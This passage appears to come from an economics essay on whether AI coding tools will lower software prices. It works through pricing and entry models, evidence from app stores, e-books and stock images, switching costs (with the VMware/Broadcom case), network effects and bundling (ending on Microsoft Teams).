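The method suits software because copies cost nothing, so almost any extra customer is worth having. Adding a cost per copy to their example shows why this matters. If each copy costs $20, the best single price is $100, which only the impatient customers pay, and the profit is $3,200. Two versions earn $3,400. If each copy costs $25, the single price earns $3,000 and two versions earn $2,900, because the cheap version brings in too little from each patient customer to make up for the $10 discount on the expensive one.

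Versioning can raise or lower prices. In the example, if copies cost the seller nothing, impatient customers pay $90 instead of the $50 they would pay under a single price. If each copy costs the seller $20, they pay $90 instead of $100, and patient customers, who would be priced out under a single price, can buy the delayed version. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, judges that the benefit of serving more people often outweighs the harm of giving some of them a worse product. Versioning requires a cheap version that the customers willing to pay the most find relatively unattractive, as *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* shows for a monopolist. Here, the delayed version is worth 40% of the immediate one to impatient customers and 60% to patient ones.

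Software companies use the same technique. Salesforce's *Sales Pricing* page lists six editions of its sales software, at $0, $25, $100, $195, $395 and $550 per user per month. Some of the difference covers the cost of AI use, but the rest reflects what larger and more demanding customers will pay. Varian notes that a cheap edition may even cost more to make than a full one, because the seller has to do extra work to reduce its quality. A fall in costs therefore doesn't reliably predict how the prices of editions will change.

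Large customers usually negotiate discounts, so they pay less than the published list price. A seller can hold its list price steady and quietly charge less to customers who might leave. According to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*, Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday are among the companies offering new discounts on AI products as customers become choosier.

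Offering each customer a separate price can also hurt sellers, because rivals can compete for one customer without cutting the price for everyone else. Varian describes a model by David Ulph and Nir Vulkan in which this makes customers better off and firms worse off if customers' tastes are fairly similar. But the model assumes that all sellers know the customers equally well, and a vendor that has served a dental practice for ten years knows more about it than a newcomer.

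### When the price does fall to marginal cost

The claim that competition will push software prices down to marginal cost long predates AI coding tools. In a talk described in *Chris Anderson on "Free" at Global Business Network* (2009), the writer Chris Anderson credited it to Bertrand and predicted a price of zero if marginal cost is zero and "competition is unlimited". Bertrand's model needs only two sellers, but its other conditions are stricter. Customers must see the products as interchangeable, know the prices and be able to switch at no cost. Each seller must be able to supply the whole market at a constant marginal cost, and the sellers must not agree, openly or tacitly, to keep prices up.

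AI coding tools mainly make products more interchangeable. Alderson says that an agent can now clone a program from a few screenshots, and points to ArtCraft, a suite of imitations of products from Excel to Photoshop. He thinks the imitations are probably not quite as good or as stable as the originals, but that the Photoshop clone arguably already has more features than GIMP, a free alternative in development for 30 years. Even a perfect clone would lack the things that Immerman and Rodriguez think customers pay for besides code. Alderson also expects much of the new software to be made for one narrow trade or even one customer, which would make products less alike.

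The tools also make switching cheaper, as Siemiatkowski argued. Alderson adds that agents can move a customer's data to a new product even when the old vendor provides no way to export it.

Coding tools have little effect on the other conditions. Software sellers could already serve extra customers at a low and steady cost, and AI gives them no new reason to stop matching one another's prices. Marginal cost may be rising, because sellers pay for the AI requests their customers make. If AI features add $10 a month to the cost of serving a dental practice, the monopoly price rises from $60 to $65 and the price with two identical sellers rises from $20 to $30.

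Alderson argues that software margins are high because too few people could write software to meet demand, so the margins should disappear as agents end the shortage. In the models above, a shortage of developers raises the cost of writing a program but does not change the price a given set of sellers charges. The shortage can keep prices high only by keeping rivals out or by making a product hard to imitate. His forecast therefore holds only if cheaper development brings in more sellers, or closer imitations, than the market has now.

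## What happens to prices when cheaper development brings in new sellers

In the models so far, cheaper development left prices unchanged because the number of sellers was fixed. In real markets, sellers come and go. Economists call the arrival of new sellers entry, and it is the main way savings on development reach customers.

### How many sellers a market can support

Developing and maintaining the dental program cost $50,000 a month when spread over ten years. Rounding that down to $40,000 gives a whole number of sellers. The marginal cost is still $20. Quantities are still measured in hundreds of practices, so the fixed cost enters the formulas as 400.

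In Cournot's model, a seller's quantity equals its margin, so its monthly earnings are the margin squared. A seller with a margin of $20 serves 2,000 practices and earns 20 × 20 = 400, or $40,000. With n sellers, the margin is 80 / (n + 1). Newcomers stop arriving when the next one could no longer cover its fixed cost, at about:

(80 / (n + 1))² = fixed cost

If each seller has a fixed cost of $40,000 a month, the market supports three sellers at a price of $40. A fourth would push the price down to $36 and earn only $25,600 a month, which wouldn't cover its fixed cost, so it stays out. If the fixed cost is $4,000 a month, the market supports 11 sellers at about $26.70.

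| Fixed cost per seller, per month | Cut | Sellers | Price | All sellers' fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | None | 3 | $40.00 | $120,000 |
| $30,800 | 23% | 3 | $40.00 | $92,400 |
| $20,000 | 50% | 4 | $36.00 | $80,000 |
| $4,000 | 90% | 11 | $26.70 | $44,000 |
| $400 | 99% | 39 | $22.00 | $15,600 |

If each developer produces 30% more, the gain in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured, a team's development costs fall by 23%. That isn't enough to bring in a fourth seller, which would take a cut of at least 36%, so the three existing sellers keep the whole saving. Savings of the size measured so far might therefore leave prices unchanged in a small market like this one.

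Ignoring the need for a whole number of sellers, the margin equals the square root of the fixed cost. Cutting the fixed cost to a quarter halves the margin, and a 90% cut leaves about a third of it. The margin shrinks more slowly than the cost because newcomers take customers from existing sellers, so each seller spreads its fixed cost over fewer practices. Because eleven sellers each write the same program, the industry's total fixed cost falls by 63%, not 90%.

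Steven Salop's 1979 model gives the same rule as Cournot's, but for products that differ. The 10,000 practices are spread evenly around an imaginary circle, and so are the programs. The distance between a practice and a program measures how badly the program suits that practice, with a full lap of the circle equal to $100 a month of inconvenience. Every practice buys one program. A seller that cuts its price by $1 wins 50 practices from each neighbour but gives up $1 on every customer it already has. The gain and the loss balance when its margin in dollars is a hundredth of its number of customers. A fixed cost of $40,000 then supports five sellers at $40, and a fixed cost of $4,000 supports 15 at about $26.70.

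If sellers of identical products compete on price, as in Bertrand's model, a newcomer that expects the price to fall to $20 stays out, and the first seller keeps charging $60. Cutting the fixed cost by 90%, to $4,000, doesn't change this, because the newcomer would have no margin to cover it. The threat of entry may still hold the price down if the first seller is slow to respond, since a newcomer could undercut it for a while and then leave. Cheaper development reduces what the newcomer risks. A practice that could write its own program poses a similar threat.

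### When buyers have personal tastes

In Salop's model, buyers differ in an orderly way, and a new seller always enters close to another seller's customers. Preferences among programs may be less orderly. One dentist likes a calendar layout, while another wants the program that a friend uses. The logit model, a standard tool for studying such choices, gives each buyer a random liking for each product, measured in dollars, and a number m sets how strong these tastes are. With m = 15, a practice's liking for different programs has a standard deviation of about $19 a month.

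Suppose again that every practice buys one program. A seller that raises its price by $1 loses a share of its customers equal to (1 − 1/n) / m, which is 4.4% with three sellers. The best margin is the one at which this loss just cancels the extra dollar from everyone who stays:

margin = m × n / (n − 1)

With m = 15, the margin is $22.50 with three sellers and $16.50 with 11, and it never falls below $15 no matter how many sellers there are. If sellers can enter freely and each has a fixed cost of $40,000, the market supports four sellers and the price is $40. Cutting the fixed cost by 90% raises the number of sellers to 38 but lowers the price only to $35.40. Customers gain mainly because they have more programs to choose from and are more likely to find one they like.

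The logit formula is one special case. In *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016) covered many other patterns of taste. They proved that, with many sellers, the margin is proportional to the expected gap in value between a buyer's favourite product and the runner-up. A seller can charge its keenest customers a markup of roughly that size before they leave, so extra sellers lower the price only to the extent that they narrow the gap.

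How quickly the margin shrinks depends on how common extreme tastes are. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of sellers if tastes are spread evenly between two fixed limits, but far more slowly if they follow the bell curve. Gabaix and colleagues compare margins under the bell curve with those in Cournot's model, setting the margin with ten sellers at 100% in both.

| Sellers | Margin if tastes follow the bell curve | Margin in Cournot's model |
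|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 61% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 0.001% |

When extreme tastes are more common still, margins can even rise as sellers multiply, because each new product may become somebody's passion.

Some evidence suggests that real markets behave like this. Gabaix and colleagues cite Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, who found that margins in small American markets fell quickly as the number of firms rose from one to three, then levelled off above zero. They also cite mutual funds, where fees in most types of fund stayed above 1% of the money invested, even with hundreds of funds competing. These cases fit the theory, but the results would be much the same if buyers didn't compare products.

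The proof assumes that all sellers are alike and that a buyer's liking for a new product is unrelated to their liking for existing ones. A clone violates the second assumption because anyone who loves the original program will like a good copy almost as much. This nearly closes the gap between a buyer's favourite and runner-up. In the logit example, suppose imitation halves the strength of tastes, to m = 7.5, while the fixed cost stays at $40,000. The price falls to $35 with only two sellers, slightly below the price with 38 sellers of distinctive products. If the fixed cost also falls by 90%, there are 19 sellers and the price is $27.90. Using coding agents to copy a rival's features may therefore lower prices more than using them to launch another original program.

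### When sellers spend the savings on competing

John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued that sellers choose much of their fixed cost, which the analysis so far has taken as given. He developed the idea partly with Avner Shaked in the 1980s. Every seller must pay some minimum to offer a product, but it decides how much more to spend on improving or promoting it.

A market may have room for only a few sellers, however cheap it is to start, if extra spending wins customers from every rival and a better product costs hardly more to supply to each customer. When the minimum cost falls, new sellers enter and put pressure on the established ones. One of the established sellers can pull ahead by spending more, and the others must match it or lose their customers, so the cost of competing rises again. Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. He found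 that large markets could support many small producers where firms advertised little, but that a few firms kept a large share of even the biggest markets where advertising was heavy.

Software fits his conditions well, since a new feature costs money to write and almost nothing to copy. A simple contest shows the effect in numbers. Hold the price at $40 and let all 10,000 practices buy, so that the sellers share $200,000 a month in margins. They divide the customers according to what they spend on features and marketing, and a seller that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.4 times as many. If each seller spends the amount that earns it the most, the results are:

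| Sellers | Each one's spending on competing | Left over to pay the minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| 3 | $55,600 | $11,100 |
| 4 | $46,900 | $3,100 |
| 5 | $40,000 | $0 |

Three sellers survive when the minimum cost is $10,000 a month. Cutting that cost by 90% lets a fourth survive. A fifth would earn nothing even if the minimum cost were zero.

AI tools also make features cheaper to build, and every seller can buy the same tools. If a dollar paid for twice as many features at every company, no company would gain an advantage, and any that cut its spending would lose customers. Each would therefore spend as much as before, and dentists would get a much better program for the same $40. The list price would stay the same, but the price adjusted for quality would fall.

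The argument depends on how strongly customers respond to a seller's spending. If doubling its spending won a seller only 1.4 times as many customers, the same 90% cut in the minimum cost would raise the number of sellers from 10 to 100. For a simple job like booking appointments, dentists may soon have all the features they want, and Sutton's logic would then apply mainly to marketing. Sellers with equal access to the tools may also benefit unequally, since newcomers have no old code to maintain.

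Free programs can also restrain prices, and cheaper development should encourage people to write them. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) models the supply of open-source projects and finds that when only professional developers use AI, the number of projects and their average quality rise. But when ordinary users also use the software through AI, developers lose some of the user attention that they turn into income, so they have less reason to share new projects.

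### Products that buyers never find

A cheaper rival doesn't push down a seller's price if the seller's customers have never heard of the rival. In the logit example, suppose that each dental practice chooses among only three programs it happens to come across. Each seller then competes with two others for any given customer, and the margin is $22.50 however many programs exist. Cutting the fixed cost by 90% raises the number of sellers from five to 56, but the price stays at $42.50. Each seller ends up with about 180 practices instead of 2,000.

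In app stores, the supply of new apps can grow much faster than the attention available for them. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Apple's App Store gained about 600,000 new apps in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, double the rate a year earlier (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* puts the earlier low point at about 420,000. Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026) reported in September that submissions to Google's store had also doubled.

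Downloads rose by only 2% while new App Store releases doubled, according to Mendes (2026), *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*. Demirer and colleagues likewise found that early use of new apps was flat. In the third quarter of 2026, app store downloads worldwide rose 0.1% from a year earlier, to 37.6 billion, according to Sensor Tower figures in a Taiwanese news report, 吳 (2026), *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*. Spending inside apps grew 4.4%, to $45 billion. Apple's finance chief described the App Store's results for the same quarter as "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026).

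Spending per download therefore rose by about 4%. This is a poor measure of price, because people keep paying for apps they downloaded years ago, and revenue from AI apps doubled over the year. Still, these totals show no sign that hundreds of thousands of new apps have made apps cheaper.

Some of the savings may be going to advertising. AppLovin, which helps app makers find users, increased its revenue by 55% to $2.2 billion in the same quarter and kept 66% of it as profit. Its chief executive said its gaming business had grown by nearly 50%, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *AppLovin posts record revenue of $2.2bn in Q3* (2026), although the mobile games market was shrinking. AppLovin may have taken business from other advertising firms, but its results also fit a market in which apps have become cheap to write and are still expensive to promote.

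### Books, stock images and made-to-order art

Books give a longer record than apps. Like programs, e-books cost almost nothing to copy, and since late 2022 AI has made them much cheaper to write. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new e-books on Amazon in 30 categories. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. For a random sample of 333,000 titles, they also recorded each book's price and number of ratings, which they used to measure readership.

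They then tested whether prices fell further in the categories and months with more new books, and found no statistically significant effect, though they could have missed a small one. Half of the books were also available through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that costs $12 a month. Its catalogue has grown from 600,000 titles in 2014 to more than 5 million, so subscribers can choose from far more books without paying for each one.

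Most readers never notice many of the new books. In the eight subjects they examined in full, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who first appeared in 2024 or 2025 and had already published at least 50 titles. One had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 had no ratings. But readers did want some of the new books. In a revised version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that books containing AI text raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025.

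*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran AI detection on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released from January 2023 to March 2026 and matched them to daily Amazon sales. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, copies sold 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold. The average price, calculated as revenue divided by copies sold, rose by about 22%. The mix of books changed, so this doesn't show that any particular book became more expensive, but it is hard to reconcile with a price war.

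Authors lost sales instead. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that earnings per book from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale fell in six of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, earnings fell in seven of the eight, all except fantasy and horror, the genre that AI reached latest. Comparisons between genres can't prove that AI caused the falls, but the logit model predicts this pattern when new products take customers from old ones without reducing margins much.

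Evidence from books could overstate the effect of new sellers on software prices, because a reader can try an unknown author for one evening while a dental practice must commit its records to a new program. It could also understate the effect, because two appointment programs may be full substitutes for each other and two novels never are.

Stock images provide a better experiment but no information on price, because the marketplace studied charges one price for all images and new sellers could not lower it. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares 1,841 search terms before and after this large marketplace allowed AI images in December 2022. The marketplace banned AI images from searches built around real brands, such as Starbucks, and these serve as the control group. The latest estimates, in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), are that the number of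 new images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, so the average new image sold about a quarter less often than before. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. An earlier draft put the rise in images at 78% and in sales at 39%, which suggests the exact sizes are uncertain.

Prices did fall in one market, where Chinese customers commission anime-style pictures from freelance artists. In October 2022, hackers leaked an image model from the company NovelAI, and artists in China could suddenly produce such pictures for almost nothing. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, compared orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper designs, which the model couldn't make. They report that the average price fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. A 64% fall in price with 121% more orders would reduce revenue,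 so these figures can't all be ordinary percentages. They are consistent if they are changes in logarithms, which would mean that the price fell by about 47% and orders more than tripled. Part of the fall may reflect a shift towards small personal orders, since commercial prices stayed fairly stable.

New sellers played almost no part in the price drop, since artists who had joined the platform before the leak won 97% of the orders afterwards. Prices fell because artists draw each commission from scratch, so the model cut the marginal cost of every order, and competing artists passed much of the saving on to customers. Freelance developers also write custom software anew for each customer, so its price should follow the cost of writing code far more closely than a subscription price does.

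## Switching costs, network effects and bundles

The last section assumed that newcomers could win any customer who preferred their program at its price. In practice, business software customers usually give something up when they switch. They may have to pay for the move, use a different program from their colleagues, or lose a package deal. Each of these lets an established seller charge more than a newcomer for an equally good product.

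### What it costs to leave

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to any investment in the current seller that a customer would have to repeat with a new one, such as learning a program's commands. A business that switches would also have to load years of records into the new software, connect it to other programs and retrain its staff.

Suppose a company rents a program for customer records, and a rival offers an equally good one for $50 per user a month. Moving would cost $1,200 per user, and the company compares offers over a 24-month contract. With the rival it would pay $1,200 in subscriptions and $1,200 for the move, which comes to $100 a month. The current seller can therefore charge up to $100 without losing the company, provided the program is worth that much to it:

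highest price = rival's price + (cost of moving ÷ months in the contract)

Cheaper development affects this limit only through the rival's price. If AI tools let the rival charge $40, the limit drops to $90, and the current seller can still charge $50 more than its competitor. Halving the cost of moving instead lowers the limit to $75, as would halving the rival's price. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) points out that switching costs hinder customers from changing suppliers even when another supplier becomes more efficient. This applies to a newcomer that uses AI to build its product cheaply.

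### Low prices first, high prices later

Captive customers are profitable, so sellers compete hard to sign them up. Suppose two identical dental programs each cost $20 a month to run. A practice will use one of them for two contracts of 24 months, and switching programs between contracts would cost it $240, or $10 a month over the second contract. In that contract the rival can't charge less than $20 without losing money, so the current seller charges $30 and makes $240. Both sellers foresee this, so each will give up as much as $240 to win the first contract, and its price falls to $10 a month.

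A vendor that charges $10 a month for a two-year contract and $30 a month for a two-year renewal is using what Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. Over four years the customer pays $960, which equals the vendor's cost of serving it. If AI made switching free, both contracts would cost $20 a month. Renewing customers would pay a third less and new customers would pay twice as much, but the four-year total would stay the same. A fall in renewal prices alone therefore doesn't show that software has become cheaper.

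The early discount rarely makes up fully for the higher price later. Customers who expect to be locked in give less weight to a discount today because they also care about the future price, so sellers have less reason to offer one. Sellers may also focus on their own customers instead of competing for their rivals', or spend the money on marketing that benefits customers little. Klemperer reports that in most models, switching costs raise profits. He acknowledged in 2005 that there was little convincing evidence from real markets, although some laboratory experiments agreed with the models.

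Many sellers charge old and new customers the same price, which gives newcomers an opening. Suppose a seller has 1,000 captive practices paying $30 a month and could win 100 new ones by cutting the price to $25. The new practices would add $500 a month in margin, but the seller would lose $5,000 a month on the existing ones. So the seller keeps its price at $30, and a newcomer can win the new practices at $25. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, and it tends to shrink large sellers over time. It helps newcomers most in growing markets. A newcomer that must take customers from established sellers to reach a workable size still has to overcome their switching costs. Cheaper development reduces that workable size, so more newcomers should be able to survive on new customers alone.

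### VMware after Broadcom bought it

VMware makes software that divides one physical server into many virtual ones, and large companies run much of their computing on it. The chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware in late 2023 for $61 billion. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Broadcom announced in December 2023 that it would replace perpetual licences, which customers buy once and keep, with subscriptions, some for bundles of products. Prices rose for many customers, so the case is a good test of how much a seller can charge when its own costs haven't gone up.

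Constellation Research's *Broadcom CEO Tan takes VMware victory lap* reported that VMware's spending fell from an average of $2.4 billion a quarter before Broadcom bought it to $1.2 billion by late 2024. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, rose from under 30% to 70%. These figures imply that quarterly revenue rose from at most $3.4 billion to about $4 billion, so roughly a third or more of the extra profit came from customers paying more in total, and the rest from lower spending.

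Estimates of the price rises vary widely, and the highest come from parties in dispute with Broadcom. CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, has complained to the European Commission about the changes. The European Cloud Competition Observatory, a monitoring body under CISPE's auspices, puts the rises at 800% to 1,500% for CISPE's members and about 1,050% for the American phone company AT&T in its *2nd ECCO Report on Broadcom Appendix* (2025). Customers who signed for three years typically got 30% to 50% off the increase. Tesco, the British supermarket chain, puts its rise at around 175%, according to The Next Web's *Tesco is migrating 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom*.

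A broader survey found much smaller increases. In February 2026, Channel Dive reported on a poll of 302 North American IT decision-makers by CloudBolt, which makes software for managing cloud costs. In 2024, 73% of organisations had expected their VMware costs to more than double, but only 14% said this had happened. Increases of 25% to 49% were the most common. Part of the difference may be that cloud companies could previously pay monthly for what they used, while the new subscriptions billed them a fixed amount in advance.

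Few customers left VMware quickly. In the CloudBolt survey, 86% were reducing their use of it, but only 4% had moved off it completely. One respondent said that undoing a decade of dependence was taking 18 to 24 months. The European Cloud Competition Observatory says all but one of CISPE's members accepted the new terms. The exception had workloads that suited an open-source alternative, but the move still took several months and involved all 400 of its employees.

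The product was also hard to replace. Gartner's *Assessing the Technical Challenges of vSphere Migrations* (2024) found no direct substitute for VMware's main server product. In Haranas's *VMware Price Hike Fears Are 'Settling Down' In AI Era* (2026), Justin Giardina said that customers who switched to a cheaper product would get only a fifth of the features. Giardina is technology chief of a company that sells VMware services, so he has an interest in customers staying.

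Broadcom could afford to lose some customers. When another copy costs almost nothing to supply, a 40% price rise raises profit as long as the seller keeps more than 71% of its sales volume, and a tenfold rise does so if it keeps more than a tenth. Revenue from Broadcom's infrastructure software, which includes VMware and other products, grew 26% in its 2025 financial year. Growth slowed early in 2026, but revenue in the quarter that ended on 2 August was $8.75 billion, up 29% from a year earlier, according to Broadcom (2026).

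The longer-term response may be larger. Tesco is moving about 40,000 servers off VMware and suing Broadcom for more than £100 million. In Ars Technica's *“Negative” views of Broadcom driving thousands of VMware migrations, rival says* (2026), Nutanix, a competitor, claims to have won about 30,000 VMware customers. In *Nine in 10 VMware customer looking to switch vendors*, Hale (2026) reported in October that most surveyed customers still wanted to leave because of licence costs. Channel Dive cites a Gartner forecast that VMware's market share will fall from roughly 70% in 2024 to around 40% by 2029. If that proves right, Broadcom will have given up some of VMware's future sales for higher revenue now.

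The case fits the earlier result that fixed costs don't determine what a given seller charges. VMware's spending halved while its prices rose, and its customers were as locked in before the sale as after it. Broadcom also changed what it was selling, so this isn't a clean measurement. Some customers now pay for products they didn't have before and, according to the European Cloud Competition Observatory, neither wanted nor needed.

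Regulators have acted more slowly than VMware's prices have risen. In January 2026 Broadcom signalled that it would close the European program through which cloud companies sell VMware. CISPE then complained that its members' costs had risen by more than 1,000% in total. Reuters reported in July that four associations of business technology users had joined CISPE in asking for emergency measures, and that the Commission had questioned the licensing changes. Broadcom disputes the allegations and says the largest cloud companies fund CISPE, according to ITPro's *CISPE vs Broadcom continues, but this time it’s bringing friends*. Microsoft and Amazon are associate members of CISPE.

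A separate case in the EU's General Court challenges Broadcom's purchase of VMware. El Español's *La Justicia europea denuncia la "conducta hostil" de Broadcom* (2026) reported in November that the court had refused to tell Broadcom which cloud companies were supporting the challenge, because of the risk of reprisals. CISPE says only about 20 of the 1,000 European companies that used to sell VMware products still do.

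### Whether AI makes moving cheaper

Agents can move a customer's records, as Siemiatkowski and Alderson expect, and can also rewrite the connections to the customer's other systems. A newcomer could also write the conversion tools once and offer them free to every customer of an established vendor, which would turn part of each customer's switching cost into a development cost for the newcomer.

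*The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) draws on the research literature to identify which switching work agents handle well and which they don't. They do well at connecting programs through published interfaces, where the requirements are clear and there are many similar examples to learn from. They do badly with old systems whose parts depend on one another in undocumented ways, or whose business rules exist only in employees' heads. The customers most locked in to large vendors tend to have such systems. The paper reports no measurements of its own, and agents have improved since it appeared in May.

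The $1,200 move from the earlier example shows why even very capable agents might not bring the cost of switching close to zero. The example's split between tasks is invented.

| Part of the move | Cost per user without agents | Cost per user with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Converting the records | $300 | $30 |
| Rebuilding connections to other programs | $400 | $100 |
| Running both systems and checking the results | $300 | $270 |
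| Retraining staff | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $1,200 | $600 |
| Highest price the current seller can charge | $100 a month | $75 a month |

Agents cut the total of the first two costs by more than 80%, but the last two depend on people learning and checking. Companies will probably let agents do more of the checking as their trust in the agents grows. In the CloudBolt survey, the complexity and risk of moving were among the main reasons for staying with VMware, so a reliable agent could make a large difference to those moves.

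AI also gives sellers new ways to keep customers. Klotz expects vendors to add assistants that adapt to each customer, and thinks vendors are more likely to spend their own savings on such features than to cut prices. Suppose the current program's assistant saves each user $60 a month more than a new one would at first, because it has learned from the company's records. If a new assistant closes that gap steadily over ten months, leaving costs another $300 per user. The total cost of moving then rises from $600 to $900 per user, and the highest price the seller can charge rises from $75 to $87.50, which reverses half of the reduction from using agents.

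How much an AI assistant raises switching costs depends on who holds what it has learned. If that knowledge comes entirely from the customer's own records, and the customer can export them, a rival's assistant could read the same records in an afternoon. But a customer who switches would lose whatever the assistant learned from years of staff corrections that the seller stores in its own format.

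Sellers have a strong reason to restrict access to data. They can limit how fast other programs read it, charge for the connection, or forbid automated copying in the contract. An AI agent can get around a technical limit by using the screen as a person would, but its owner would still breach a contract that forbids automated copying. Klemperer describes an older example of the same strategy, in which Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades would not fit. He also mentions allegations that IBM and Microsoft deliberately made their products incompatible with competitors'.

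A company that writes its own replacement for a vendor's software no longer depends on the vendor but comes to depend on an AI supplier. Klotz thinks this dependence is easier to end, because the company keeps its code and several suppliers offer similar models.

### Programs that are worth more because others use them

Some programs would be hard to leave even if moving cost nothing, because they become more useful to each user as more people use them. This network effect is direct when people exchange files or messages. It is indirect when a popular program attracts more add-ons, more consultants and more job applicants who already know how to use it.

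Suppose a document program is worth $30 a month to a user on its own, plus 50 cents for each of the 100 people she works with who also use it. The established program is then worth $80 a month to her, and at a price of $60 it leaves her $20 better off. A newcomer with identical features but no users is worth only $30 to her, so it must charge less than $10 to win her. If serving her costs the newcomer $20 a month, it can't do that without losing money. But if she and her 100 contacts moved together, the newcomer's program would also be worth $80 to her, and a price of $59 would win them all.

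Newcomers to these markets face a coordination problem, because each user would switch if the others did but stays because she expects them to stay. Klemperer's survey describes a model by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro in which, if everyone believes that a firm like Microsoft could win back any customers it lost, they all choose that firm, even if it never offers the best quality or a low price. Large firms may also prefer to stay incompatible with smaller ones, because compatibility would let the smaller firms' customers benefit from the large network.

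If users coordinate well, competition can be unusually fierce because sellers must compete for the whole group at once. An employer solves the coordination problem within its company by choosing software for all its staff. Coordination between companies is harder because a firm has to exchange files with clients, accountants and suppliers who each choose their own software. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that the practical importance of network effects is exaggerated, though Klemperer thinks this is probably a minority view.

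VMware benefits from indirect network effects. According to the European Cloud Competition Observatory, its software is the only option certified for certain uses, such as running SAP's database. A competitor with an equally good product would still have to persuade SAP to test and certify it. Making code cheaper to write doesn't remove that obstacle, because the competitor has to wait for SAP.

AI helps more with incompatible file formats. Suppose an agent translates between the two document programs well enough to preserve 80% of the benefit of working with others. The newcomer's program would then be worth $70 to a user who moves alone. If it sold for its $20 running cost, she would be $50 better off with it, so the established seller could charge at most $30 to keep her. Without the translation, the established seller could charge $70.

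Coding agents could also reproduce add-ons. A rival to a program with thousands of add-ons may not have to match them all, because each customer usually needs only a few, and an agent might write those to order. Retraining staff may be less of an obstacle to switching if employees can ask an agent to operate an unfamiliar program for them. None of this helps a user whose colleagues hold their conversations in the old program and don't want to move.

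AI could also create new network effects. Klotz notes that agents work best on tasks that resemble their training data. So they may handle widely used programs, which have years of public documentation and sample code, better than new ones. If so, customers who rely on agents would have another reason to choose a program that many others already use.

### Why sellers put programs in bundles

Bundling gives a seller an advantage even without switching costs or network effects. The economist George Stigler described the basic case in 1963. Suppose one customer would pay $120 for a design program and $40 for a video program, and a second customer would pay $40 and $120. If the seller sells the programs separately, the best price for each is $120, which only one customer will pay. Both customers would buy at $40, but the seller would collect only $80 per program. Separate sales of the two programs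 bring in at most $240. Both customers value the pair at $160, so a bundle at that price brings in $320.

Whether this makes software cheaper depends on which of the first section's meanings of "cheaper" applies. The price per program falls from $120 to $80, but each customer's spending rises from $120 to $160. Customers are no better off, because in both cases they pay exactly what the software is worth to them.

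Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods* extended the idea to bundles of hundreds or thousands of products. A seller can't easily predict how much a customer will value one program, but can predict the value of a large bundle much better because the programs a customer likes offset those the customer doesn't care about. The table shows the effect when each program is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a month to each customer, liking one program is unrelated to liking another, and copies cost nothing. The last two columns are averages over all potential customers.

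| Programs in the bundle | Best price per program | Share of customers who buy | Seller's revenue per program | Value customers keep, per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| 2 | $40.80 | 67% | $27.20 | $13.70 |
| 20 | $40.80 | 92% | $37.70 | $9.40 |
| 100 | $44.50 | 97% | $43.20 | $5.60 |

With 100 programs, about two-thirds of customers value the whole bundle at between $4,710 and $5,290. The seller can set a price just below that range and sell to nearly everyone. Compared with buying programs separately, customers are slightly better off with a bundle of two but worse off with larger bundles, even though more of them get the software and each program costs less.

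The result depends on copies being nearly free. If each copy in Stigler's case cost $50 to supply, separate sales would earn $140 and the bundle $120, because the bundle would include a program that costs $50 to supply but that the customer values at $40. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that, with values spread evenly as in the table, a very large bundle earns less than separate sales once supplying each product costs more than about 41% of the most any customer would pay for it. Simple bundling also works less well when some groups of customers value everything more than others do. The seller then earns more by offering several bundles at different prices, much like Salesforce's editions.

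Bundles can also discourage competitors from entering a market. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) found in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* that this can happen to a company with a single product even if its product is better or costs less to make. A customer who already has the bundle gets the included program at no extra cost, so the newcomer can charge only for how much better its program is. A seller with a large bundle can also enter a new market by adding one more program, and may take most of the customers from the company that created the market.

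### Microsoft Teams

Microsoft launched Teams, its app for messaging, calls and video meetings, as a default part of Office 365 and Microsoft 365, the subscription packages that contain Word, Excel and Outlook. Slack, a competing messaging service now owned by Salesforce, complained to the European Commission, which opened a formal investigation in July 2023. The Commission took the preliminary view that Microsoft was dominant in office software for businesses and had unlawfully tied Teams to it since at least April 2019. It was also concerned that competing products couldn't work properly with Microsoft's programs. Microsoft began selling some packages without Teams during the investigation, but the Commission found this insufficient.

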